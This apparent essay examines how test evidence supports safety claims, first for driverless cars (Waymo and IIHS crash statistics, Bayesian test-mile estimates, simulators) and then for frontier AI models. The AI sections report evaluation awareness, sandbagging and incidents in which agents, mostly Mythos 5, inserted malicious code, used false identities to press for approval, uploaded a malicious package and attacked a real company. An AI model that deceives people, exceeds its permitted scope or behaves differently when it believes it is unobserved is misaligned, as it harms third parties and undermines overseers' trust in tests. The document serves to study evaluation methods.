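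A record with no deaths is the most favourable case. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injury rates take fewer miles to test because injuries are more common. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety before the cars went on sale.

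Kalra noted in the RAND commentary *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) that 10,000 cars could drive the 275 million miles in six weeks. A company can therefore gather the evidence quickly only after it has put thousands of cars on the road, and a regulator would like to have the evidence before then.

### What Waymo's record supports

Waymo, which began as Google's project, has now driven almost that distance. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number expected of average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from its published percentages and differences. The intervals are exact Poisson intervals, which allow for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but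 treat the human benchmark as known.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

Chance is a minor problem with numbers like these, and most of the remaining doubt is about the benchmark. Companies must report every crash in which anyone alleges an injury, but human drivers do not report roughly 32% of their injury crashes to the police. Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that correction, the first reduction would be about 74%. The other two benchmarks have no such correction, which probably makes human drivers look somewhat safer than they are.

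Waymo counts its own vehicles in crashes, so it has to compare them with human-driven vehicles in crashes. In 2022 American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, so using the number of crashes instead would almost halve the human benchmark.

Waymo takes its benchmark from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day because nobody publishes human mileage by the hour. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, which is appropriate for judging the effect of replacing today's drivers but does not show how the cars compare with a sober, attentive driver. The crash record is for the whole service, including the staff who advise a car when it requests help, so it would not carry over to the same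 software without them.

Some outcomes are still too rare to judge. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not driven far enough to detect a significant difference. It also has too few freeway miles for a comparison. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even with no deaths, that distance would only just meet RAND's condition, and a single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. There were 9 head-on collisions that set off an airbag, against 13 expected, which is not a significant difference.

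The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, has examined the record independently. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and finds 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human one. IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure.

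The researchers had to act as the test oracle, reading reports of 736 crashes from several companies and deciding which ones a reasonable person would have reported. They chose 22%, and only 64 of these involved Waymo cars in driverless operation. If stricter readers had counted 50% more, the reduction would have been about 53%, so the conclusion that Waymo's cars crash less often is much better supported than the exact percentage.

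Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, but other companies do not, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types across all companies that report, which requires no mileage but does not measure rates. A crash type can make up a larger share of a company's crashes even when its rate is lower. Front-to-rear collisions make up about 17% of the injury crashes expected from human drivers and 48% of Waymo's, yet Waymo had only about half as many of them as expected from human drivers. Their share was higher because Waymo reduced other types even more, including a 96% reduction in intersection crashes.

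### Starting from the worst reasonable belief

A developer about to send out its first empty car has no such record. It may have other evidence, from simulation or analysis of the car's backup systems, and Bayesian inference can combine this with a modest number of test miles. But Bayesian inference requires a prior, and no assessor can justify a probability for every possible death rate. When a test produces few or no failures, the parts of the prior that the assessor cannot justify can determine the result.

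*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) uses conservative Bayesian inference. Before the road test, the assessor specifies only a confidence θ that the car meets an engineering goal of at most ε deaths per mile, and a lower bound on the death rate. The lower bound is there because tyres and engines sometimes fail however good the software is. Infinitely many priors fit these two specifications, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence, after the road test, that the death rate is no higher than a claimed value p.

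If nobody died during the test, the worst prior has just two points. It places the probability θ at ε exactly, because of all the cars that meet the goal, one that only just meets it is the least likely to produce a clean record. It places the remaining 1 − θ barely above p. Any lower, and that probability would support the claim. Any higher, and a clean record would be stronger evidence against it, because such a car would be more likely to have killed someone. After n miles without a death, Bayes' rule gives

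confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. Solving for n gives, to a close approximation,

n = [ln 19 − ln(θ / (1 − θ))] / (p − ε)

In Zhao and colleagues' example, p is the death rate with human drivers, 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, and the goal is a rate 100 times lower. They calculate the distance for prior confidence of 10% and 90%. The other two rows use the same formula.

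| Confidence in the goal before the test | Odds before the test | Miles without a death for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 476 million |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 273 million |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 69 million |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 0 |

An undecided assessor would need almost exactly RAND's 275 million miles. An assessor who is already 90% confident needs a quarter as much driving, but that driving raises the odds only from 9:1 to 19:1, a likelihood ratio of about 2. The rest of the confidence was there before testing began, so the 90% needs a strong justification. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from a simple backup system that brings the car to a safe stop without using machine learning, since engineers can verify such a system by conventional methods. They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown how to support beliefs strong enough for the safety levels people want from these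 cars.

The method also rules out any claim stronger than the engineering goal, however far the cars drive with a clean record, because the assessor has given no reason to believe they are safer than that.

After a single death, the worst prior moves the probability θ from the goal down to the floor, because an almost perfect car is the least likely to have killed anyone. Zhao and colleagues set the floor at 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile. With that floor and 90% prior confidence, the death raises the distance needed to show that the car matches human drivers from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. With a floor of 10⁻¹², it would be about 0.9 billion. The floor made no difference before the death, and an assessor is unlikely to have good grounds for choosing between those two values.

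### Correlated driving and incomplete logs

All these calculations treat each mile as an independent trial. A real fleet returns to the same streets, often in the same weather, so a million miles may contain far fewer than a million independent trials. This matters more for software that interprets camera images than for a simple reactor protection system, which might have no faults at all.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a safety monitor inside the car that checks each manoeuvre the main software proposes and either allows it or intervenes. They let the chance of an error depend on whether the previous decision was right, so decisions can be correlated. They then ask how confident an assessor can be that the monitor errs in no more than 1 decision in 100. If the assessor is certain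 that decisions are independent, confidence keeps rising as correct decisions accumulate. With any doubt about independence, the most cautious estimate of confidence rises for a while and then falls towards zero, because a long run of correct decisions might come from one easy stretch of driving. The two estimates agree for longer when the doubt is smaller. A test programme that varies its routes, weather and traffic gives an assessor better reason to keep that doubt small than one that repeats the same route.

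Salako and Muhammad focus mainly on logs that leave out details. The monitor can make two kinds of error, intervening in a safe manoeuvre or allowing a dangerous one. A detailed log of 50,000 decisions might record two errors of each kind, while a coarse log would record four failures without saying which kind they were. If there are no failures, the missing detail makes no difference. But if the monitor fails once after running long enough to justify 95% confidence, a finite number of further correct decisions will restore that confidence with the coarse log, while with the detailed log it may be impossible to restore.

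This happens because the assessor has stated a belief only about the total error rate. That belief allows for a good monitor that sometimes misses a danger but never intervenes needlessly. If the one recorded failure is a needless intervention, it rules out such a monitor. Under the worst prior, the monitor must then be a bad one, and no later success can change that conclusion. The assessor can avoid this by justifying a minimum rate for each kind of error. Confidence can then recover, but in one example this takes about 10 trillion further decisions, roughly 1,000 times the number estimated from the coarse log.

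Knowing more about a failure can, oddly, leave an assessor less confident. The infinite result arises partly because the method is pessimistic enough to allow for a monitor that can never intervene needlessly, which few engineers would believe in. Even so, a calculation that treats everything in the log conservatively can be too optimistic if the log omits relevant details. An assessor with only a coarse log can guard against this by repeating the calculation for every possible combination of error types and keeping the lowest answer.

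Even with a detailed log, someone has to judge which decisions were errors. Engineers can watch what happens after the monitor allows a manoeuvre, but if it brakes, they can't see what would have happened otherwise. A safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary, so they have to simulate the alternative, including how other drivers might have reacted. Salako and Muhammad assume that these judgements are correct.

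### Simulators and chosen scenarios

Developers also use simulators to create dangerous situations that a car rarely meets on the road. The result is usually a pass rate over a set of scenarios, which is easy to mistake for a measure of safety.

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on the University of Michigan's test track. It showed 6 of the 14 driving competencies they looked for, and it crashed about 3 times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. Neither the pass rate nor the crash rate can be calculated from the other. Scenario tests measure only how likely the car is to crash in each situation. To get a crash rate, engineers must weight those probabilities by the operational profile,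 which here is how often per mile a car meets each situation on real roads.

Suppose a car passes 99 of 100 scenarios and always crashes in the last one. If cars meet that situation once in 10,000 miles, this car will crash 100 times per million miles, about 25 times the human rate in the IIHS study. If they meet it once in 10 million miles, it will crash 0.1 times per million miles from this cause, far below the human rate. The pass rate is 99% in both cases. The 99 passes are also weak evidence about rare failures if the testers ran each scenario only once.

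A simulator can estimate a crash rate efficiently by making dangerous events more common and then correcting for the increase. If pedestrians step into the road 1,000 times as often in the simulator as on real streets, each resulting crash counts as one thousandth of a crash. The correction depends on an accurate figure for how often pedestrians step out on real streets. If they do so ten times as often as the engineers assumed, the estimated rate of those crashes will be a tenth of the true rate.

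The engineers also need evidence that the simulator is realistic. It has to run the same software version as the car, its cameras and other sensors must make the same errors in rain or glare as real ones, and its brakes and tyres must behave like the car's. Ariane 5's flight simulations missed a fault because they used software models in place of the real guidance units. The simulated drivers must be realistic too. If they always brake to avoid a collision, the software will seem safer than it is. The engineers can check the simulator by staging the same events on a track and comparing the results, but agreement in ordinary traffic is weak evidence about emergencies.

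Waymo's road record is too short to support a claim about deaths, but the company offers some evidence from simulation. It reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of a driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This supports the claim that the software would prevent many of the fatal crashes that people cause. But the sample contains only crashes that people had, so it can't reveal crashes that only the software would cause.

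### What a detector's test score leaves out

A driving system contains learned components, such as a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images. Developers score these components on a test set of images in which people have marked the right answers. Suppose a detector misses pedestrians in 1% of the images. Two very different kinds of failure could produce that score. The detector might miss each person in an occasional frame, which would hardly matter because the camera would capture the person again a fraction of a second later. Or it might miss 1 person in 100 in every frame, perhaps because their dark clothing blends into the road.

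A score can also look better than it is because the software makes so many decisions. A monitor that is right 99.999% of the time and makes ten decisions a second will make an error about every 2.8 hours, or every 70 miles at 25 miles per hour. How many of these errors lead to a crash depends on what the rest of the car does and who is nearby. A needless intervention may be harmless on an empty street but may cause a collision in heavy traffic. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that their examples provide no calibrated way to convert a component's error rate into a risk per mile.

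In 2022, Swedish researchers published SMIRK, an open-source emergency braking system with a complete safety case for its learned pedestrian detector. The case was an early attempt to make the whole argument explicit, and it was useful because outsiders could inspect every step from the training data to the safety requirement. But SMIRK was a demonstrator that ran only in a simulator, under a deliberately narrow range of conditions. Meeting every target in the case would not show how often a real car with the same detector would hit someone. Estimating that would also require evidence about how often pedestrians appear, how the detector's errors cluster, and whether the brakes can still stop the car in time.

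More specific guidance for such arguments has since appeared in ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, which Salako and Muhammad describe as a framework for building convincing safety claims about AI inside vehicles. It adapts two older standards, ISO 26262, which covers faults in electronic systems, and ISO 21448, which covers systems that cause harm without any component being faulty. ISO 21448 fits a pedestrian detector well, since a neural network can miss someone while running exactly as its developers built it.

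### When the software keeps changing

Waymo's 271 million miles come from many software versions. Waymo pools them because dividing them into smaller groups would weaken the statistics, and it points out that researchers commonly do the same with older technologies such as automatic emergency braking. The pooled record is evidence of how the service as a whole has compared with human drivers, but it is much weaker evidence about the latest version.

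Suppose an update made Waymo's cars have serious crashes as often as human drivers do, and the fleet drove 10 million miles with it. At the benchmark rate of 0.21 per million miles, the fleet would have about two serious crashes over that distance. Waymo's total would rise from three to about five, but the reported reduction would still be about 91%, so a reader of the pooled figures would have no reason to suspect the update.

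Zhao and colleagues used eight statistical models to track the trend in disengagements, occasions when control passed from the software to a human driver, across 51 months of Waymo's testing. There were 528 of them. After the models were corrected for past bias, the best estimate of the median distance to the next disengagement was 7,000 to 8,000 miles. Zhao and colleagues consider such forecasts useful for planning tests but unsuitable for deciding whether a car is safe enough. The latest change could have made the car much worse, and the forecast would not reflect this until the next failure. Fewer disengagements also do not necessarily mean a safer car. As the software improves, the human driver may come to trust it too much and intervene too late.

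A large fleet can now collect some evidence about each software version separately. To show with 95% confidence that a new version has a lower rate of serious crashes than human drivers, the fleet would need to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash. At 3 million miles a week, that takes about five weeks. Driving RAND's 275 million miles would take the same fleet almost two years, and the software would probably be updated many times before then. For deaths, therefore, the evidence about any single version has to come mainly from sources other than its own miles on the road.

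One option is to carry over evidence from earlier versions, which requires an argument that the new version is no less safe. Salako and Muhammad cite statistical methods for doing this, but warn that their results apply only between significant updates. Another option is to release each version to a small part of the fleet first and expand as it drives safely. This limits the harm a bad update can do before someone detects it, but the release to the first cars still relies on tests done beforehand.

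Waymo decides whether a new version is ready by evaluating it against acceptance criteria for the vehicle, its driving behaviour and its operations. It sets out its reasons in a safety case whose top claim is the "absence of unreasonable risk". It uses its crash record only afterwards, to check whether this process works. This approach is sensible, and the low crash rates are evidence that the process has worked so far. An outsider who wants to know whether it worked for the current version has to examine the safety case, not the published crash figures.

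### What standards and laws ask for

ISO 26262 requires evidence about individual software components as well as the whole car. Developers rate each hazard by its severity, how often people are exposed to it and how easily someone can control it, and the rating determines how rigorous the work must be. They must then specify safety requirements, test each unit and the integrated software, and justify their confidence in tools and reused components. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is built around the safety case and lists what a reviewer should expect it to contain. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding.

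Since 2021, US federal rules have required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving systems. According to IIHS, companies do not have to report their mileage, or whether a human driver was on board for those miles. The reports therefore lack the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. IIHS considers the system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion of driverless cars. Requiring mileage, preferably by software version, would be an easy way to make the reports usable as test evidence.

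United Nations Regulation No. 157 covers a narrower technology, cars that keep their own lane on motorways. It combines track and road tests with an audit, in which the manufacturer must show that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks. Passing the tests is not enough for approval, which reflects how few situations a track can cover.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a different benchmark from Waymo's. The safety principles made under it must aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". An 82% reduction compared with all drivers does not show whether a car meets that standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Comparing the car with careful drivers would require knowing how many miles they drive and how often they crash. Waymo uses a similar benchmark, an unimpaired driver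 whose eyes are on the hazard, in simulated tests of collision avoidance. It has not turned that benchmark into a crash rate, because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state.

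## Frontier AI models: tests that the tested system may recognise

Test evidence relies on a system behaving the same way under test as in service. Pumps and reactors usually do. A driverless car may meet easier conditions on a test track than in a city, but its software does not drive more carefully because examiners are watching. Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models from developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, might behave differently when they recognise a test. They read the instructions and files that make up the test, and sometimes write in their reasoning that the situation looks artificial. Researchers call the ability to tell a test from real use "evaluation awareness".

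### The Volkswagen precedent

Volkswagen's diesel cars broke this condition years before AI models did. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published emissions measurements taken with portable equipment from three diesel cars on ordinary American roads. All three models had passed the official laboratory test. On the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, while the third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

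In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had programmed its engine software to detect emissions tests from signals such as the car's speed and steering wheel position. The software ran the emissions controls fully during a test and cut them back on the road. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

For these cars, even repeated laboratory passes had a likelihood ratio of 1. The researchers exposed the problem by measuring the same emissions in conditions that the software did not treat as a test. European regulators later added road tests to their approval process.

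Volkswagen's engineers wrote the switch on purpose, and investigators could look for it in the code. In an AI model, the same behaviour could arise without anyone intending it. Training rewards good conduct in situations developers set up, so a model could learn to behave well mainly when it detects signs of such a situation. Nobody can yet inspect a large neural network as thoroughly as an engineer can inspect engine software.

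### Anthropic's eight claims

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has much in common with an assurance case. Its first part covers misalignment, where a model pursues goals or takes actions its developers did not intend. The argument has eight claims and is mainly about two models, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2.

| | Claim, in short | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Ability |
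| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Inclination |
| 3 | Unknown misalignment that is severe and pervasive is very unlikely | Inclination |
| 4 | Expected harm from unknown severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts is low | Inclination |
| 5 | Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from the kinds in claims 2 and 4 | Safeguards |
| 6 | Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe from the kind in claim 3 | Safeguards |
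| 7 | The analysis of possible threats is sufficient | Completeness |
| 8 | Risk from misalignment that somebody engineered deliberately is low | Security |

Anthropic concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company had called the risk very low in February. In April, Anthropic rated the risk from a model called Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models".

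Claim 1 is about what a model could do without people noticing. Developers support such claims with capability tests, in which they give a model a harmful or secret task and record whether it succeeds. Anthropic acknowledges in its list of limitations that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow.

Claim 3 carries more of the argument than the others, because Anthropic has less confidence that its safeguards would stop a model that was misaligned in every context. It supports the claim on four grounds:

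- Experience with earlier models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely.
- Experience with training processes designed to be adversarial suggests that it is somewhat unlikely.
- The processes used to train these particular models are somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
- The alignment assessment, Anthropic's examination of how the models actually behave, makes it unlikely.

Together these four grounds are supposed to make the misalignment "very unlikely". Whether they do depends on how independent they are. Suppose "unlikely" means a 10% chance and "somewhat unlikely" means 30%. If the grounds are independent, the probabilities multiply to about 0.09%, or 1 in 1,100. If they all remove the same doubts, 10% remains. Some overlap seems likely, since much of what Anthropic knows about its earlier models also came from testing them. If those models recognised the tests too, the first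 and fourth grounds would both be wrong. Anthropic also lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

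That last doubt is about the denominator of the likelihood ratio. If Anthropic would have reached much the same conclusion about a more dangerous model, its conclusion is weak evidence about which kind of model it has. Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe it as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

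### "Cannot" and "would not"

The reason METR gave for agreeing is important, because "the model cannot do this" and "the model would not do this" need different tests.

To support a claim that a model cannot do a task, testers do everything they can to make it succeed. They give it tools and plenty of time, switch off the filters that block dangerous requests, and may train it further on the task. If it still fails, that is evidence of a real limit. The main defeater is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. Further training is one way to check for this, since a model that was holding back may improve much faster than one that has to learn the skill. Testers can also look for odd patterns, such as a model that solves hard problems but fails easier ones of the same kind.

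To support the claim that a model would not do something harmful, testers need to observe a model that can do it and has a reason to, in conditions close to ordinary use. Pushing the model towards harm would spoil the measurement. The main defeater is evaluation awareness, because a model could behave well only when it detects a test.

A single harmful act refutes an absolute claim that a model can't do harm or that it won't, but good test results support the two claims in different ways. If a model fails at a task even when testers try hard to make it succeed, it probably can't do the task in ordinary use either. But a model that behaves well in a hundred artificial situations may still behave badly in a real one.

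A model's capability scores are also a poor guide to what it is inclined to do. In one analysis by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), every model tried to cheat in some cybersecurity tests, but more capable models did not do so more often. AISI concluded that how developers train a model strongly affects how often it cheats.

A model's inclinations matter much less if it cannot cause a catastrophe, which is why METR found limited capabilities so reassuring. But this reassurance lasts only until developers train more capable models. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed again that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research. As models become more capable, the safety argument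 has to rely more on the claim that they would not cause a catastrophe, which is harder to test than the claim that they could not.

### How recognition weakens a clean result

Suppose an evaluator is undecided between two possibilities. A safe model never misbehaves. An unsafe model misbehaves in one in ten situations that tempt it, but only when it does not recognise the situation as a test, and it recognises 80% of tests. The unsafe model passes any one test with probability

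1 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.98

The safe model always passes and the unsafe model passes 98% of the time, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.98, or about 1.02. It raises the evaluator's confidence that the model is safe only from 50% to 50.5%. A hundred clean tests could be much stronger evidence, depending on how the unsafe model recognises them.

| What the unsafe model recognises | Chance that it passes 100 tests | Likelihood ratio | Confidence that the model is safe |
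|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 0.003% | about 38,000 | over 99.99% |
| Each test separately, with an 80% chance | 13% | 7.5 | 88% |
| All the tests, with an 80% chance, or else none | 80% | 1.25 | 56% |
| The 80 tests that tempt it, while the other 20 offer no temptation | 100% | 1 | 50% |

In the second row, the evaluator can compensate by running more tests. Reaching 95% confidence takes 146 clean tests, compared with 28 if the model recognised none. In general, if a model recognises each test independently with probability r, the number of tests needed rises by a factor of about 1/(1 − r), which is 5 at 80% recognition and 100 at 99%.

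More tests do not help in the third row, where the likelihood ratio can never exceed 1/0.8, or 1.25. This case is realistic if the tests share a clue that they are tests, such as the same invented company or unnaturally tidy files. The evaluator then needs a different kind of test, as with the infusion pump that failed only on battery power. The fourth row is also plausible, because scenarios that give the model a strong incentive to misbehave are often the least natural.

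Evaluation awareness makes the test record misleading in this calculation only because the model suspects a test more often during tests than in real use. If the same model also suspected a test in 80% of its real work, it would misbehave in 2% of tempting situations in both settings, and the test record would be a fair guide. Evaluators therefore need to know how often a model suspects a test both during tests and in real use.

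### Measuring awareness and correcting for it

The simplest measure is to read a model's written reasoning and count how often it mentions a test. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, reasoned explicitly about whether it was in training or under evaluation. Upstox quotes Anthropic's finding that this suspicion had a "moderate effect" on actions related to alignment, generally making the model more compliant. The count is a minimum, because a model may detect a test without writing that it has. Anthropic acknowledges that language models do not always put all their thinking into words.

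Anthropic believed that it had compensated for this awareness in Opus 4.6 by improving its tests, examining the model's internal activity and observing its behaviour in pilot deployments. It did not think that awareness was hiding important problems. METR (2026) disagreed in its March review of the model's sabotage risk. It thought awareness might have weakened the alignment assessment, which had missed some minor misaligned behaviour and so might have missed more. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but its confidence came partly from the public having already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

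That field record is valuable because it came from real work, so it did not depend on whether the model could recognise a test. But a few weeks of use can reveal only problems that are fairly common and noticeable to users. A model that quietly did worse work on certain tasks might cause no incident that anyone would report. Anthropic treats such sandbagging across many tasks as a separate threat within claim 5.

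A clean score on one test may also be weak evidence about other kinds of misconduct. AISI had models act as research agents inside an AI company and, in one version of the test, checked whether they would continue acts of sabotage. Mythos Preview actively did so 7% of the time, Opus 4.6 3% and Sonnet 4.6 4%, while Opus 4.7 never did. AISI advised caution because models were becoming more aware of evaluations and the tests covered only some kinds of misalignment. The limited coverage proved important for Opus 4.7. In a separate cybersecurity exercise for Anthropic, the model attacked a real company after wrongly assuming that the company was part of the exercise. This was recklessness rather than sabotage, so the clean result was not necessarily wrong, but it did not apply to this behaviour.

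### Mythos 5 in the British test

In July 2026 AISI tested how well seven models could find a protected piece of data in simulated computer networks, and two of them behaved in ways it had not expected. AISI had given the models internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters, as it usually did when testing for maximum ability.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of AI agents, which are models that work through many steps by themselves using tools such as a web browser. In 10 of these runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press for the code's approval. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

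Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of these ten runs came from Mythos 5, out of the 43 in which AISI tested it. The tenth came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, out of 35 runs. The other five models had no incidents in a combined 44 runs.

Nine runs out of 43 is 21%. If the runs were independent, a 95% interval for the true rate would be about 10% to 36%. But one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used them, so some runs influenced others. AISI had also misconfigured the instructions in some runs, which led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could not solve the task within the permitted scope. This made misbehaviour more likely, although agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. The 21% is therefore a poor estimate of how often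 Mythos 5 would act this way in ordinary use, with filters on and a task it can solve.

Even so, the incident refutes any claim that the model would never deceive people to complete a task. AISI had not told the agents to avoid social engineering (manipulating people into giving access or approval). It says it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. In effect, AISI had assumed that the agents would not manipulate people so that it could test what they were unable to do.

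AISI could not establish when the agent understood that its actions were real, or to what extent it believed the whole situation was a fictional test. AISI reports that the evidence is mixed.

### What a model writes about its situation

Anthropic had the same difficulty with four incidents in its own tests. In each, the instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 systems installed it. Throughout, the model wrote that it was in a simulation.

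In July, Anthropic took such statements largely at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It later withdrew that interpretation and accepted that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about the model's beliefs from what it wrote. A model's account of its own reasoning needs checking, like any other test artefact.

Anthropic checked this by rerunning Mythos 5 from particular points in the record with different evidence. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that were shown individual pieces of the evidence, without the history of the task, were much more likely to judge that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured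 carrying on.

The same method gave a different result for Opus 4.7, which had identified its target as a real company. Adding clues that nobody had authorised the attack made the model much less likely to proceed. The method is a better guide to either model's behaviour than the model's own explanation, because it shows which facts the behaviour depends on.

Unlike Volkswagen's cars, which ran cleaner when they detected a test, Mythos 5 did harm while writing that nothing around it was real. A model has a reason to behave well if it suspects that someone is judging its conduct, but it loses a reason to hold back if it suspects that the exercise is harmless. Evaluation awareness can therefore make a model's behaviour in a test either better or worse than in real use.

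Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. Anthropic says this was mainly because its tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted scope. A search of about 481 million transcripts, in which Claude reviewed those flagged by a first scan, found no further incidents of similar or worse severity. The four incidents weaken the support that the alignment assessment gives to claim 3 of the *Risk Report*, because the assessment had missed a serious problem in one of the main models it covered. They do not refute the claim, because Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks and had seen milder forms of the same behaviour before.

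### Why later models did better

Anthropic then built a simulated copy of the exercise in which Mythos 5 had uploaded the package. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The lower rate could be due to better training or to a difference in how the models respond to an artificial scene.

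Anthropic favours training as the explanation and has some evidence for it. Training with more alignment exercises reduced biased reasoning in a held-out evaluation, and the newest models showed it least often. However, Anthropic did not find a single root cause of the original behaviour, so it can't show that it removed one.

The case for awareness starts from the fact that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. If they would have stopped on the real internet, 30% overstates the danger. But they may have behaved well in the other 70% because they suspected they were being tested, in which case the figure is too low. Anthropic is cautious about how far the results apply to the real world, and nobody can tell from this experiment alone whether 30% is too high or too low.

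If training changed the models' inclinations, the improvement should persist as evaluators make the scene more realistic and remove clues that someone is judging the model, but it should shrink if it came from the models' awareness of being tested. Evaluators could also edit the evidence step by step, as Anthropic did with the original record, and compare the models' responses to each change.

Training could also improve the score without improving conduct in general. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training simply teaches models to game alignment benchmarks. Anthropic has added scenarios like these incidents to its pre-release checks and has published the record of the Mythos 5 incident for others to study. Both steps are useful, but later models may learn from the published text and recognise that particular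 situation without becoming more careful in others. Evaluators will therefore need new, unpublished scenarios, much as testers of reactor software need new demands after each correction.

### Safety cases as an aspiration

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about safety cases for frontier AI as nascent and proposes rethinking its foundations. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines call safety cases an aspiration. That description is fair, since reviewers in this field can accept a company's conclusion and still find the evidence for it inadequate.

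Agents make the aspiration harder to achieve because tests of them match their use less closely. A test of a chatbot can look much like its use, since both consist mostly of questions and answers. The agent runs in Anthropic's four incidents involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. The situation an agent faces in its twentieth hour depends on what it did in the first nineteen, which tools it found and what other agents left behind. Nobody can list those situations in advance or say how often each will occur, so evaluators have no operational profile to sample from. Users also tend to give agents longer and more varied tasks as the models improve, so a profile estimated this year may be wrong by next year.

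Limited evidence can still guide decisions. AISI could change its own practice without knowing how often Mythos 5 misbehaves in general. It now intends to justify internet access case by case, monitor tests as they run, and check that agents can solve each task by the intended route. If the risk turns out to be smaller than AISI feared, it will have lost little by taking these precautions. Removing a safeguard, or giving a model control over something irreversible, needs much stronger evidence because a mistake could be catastrophic.

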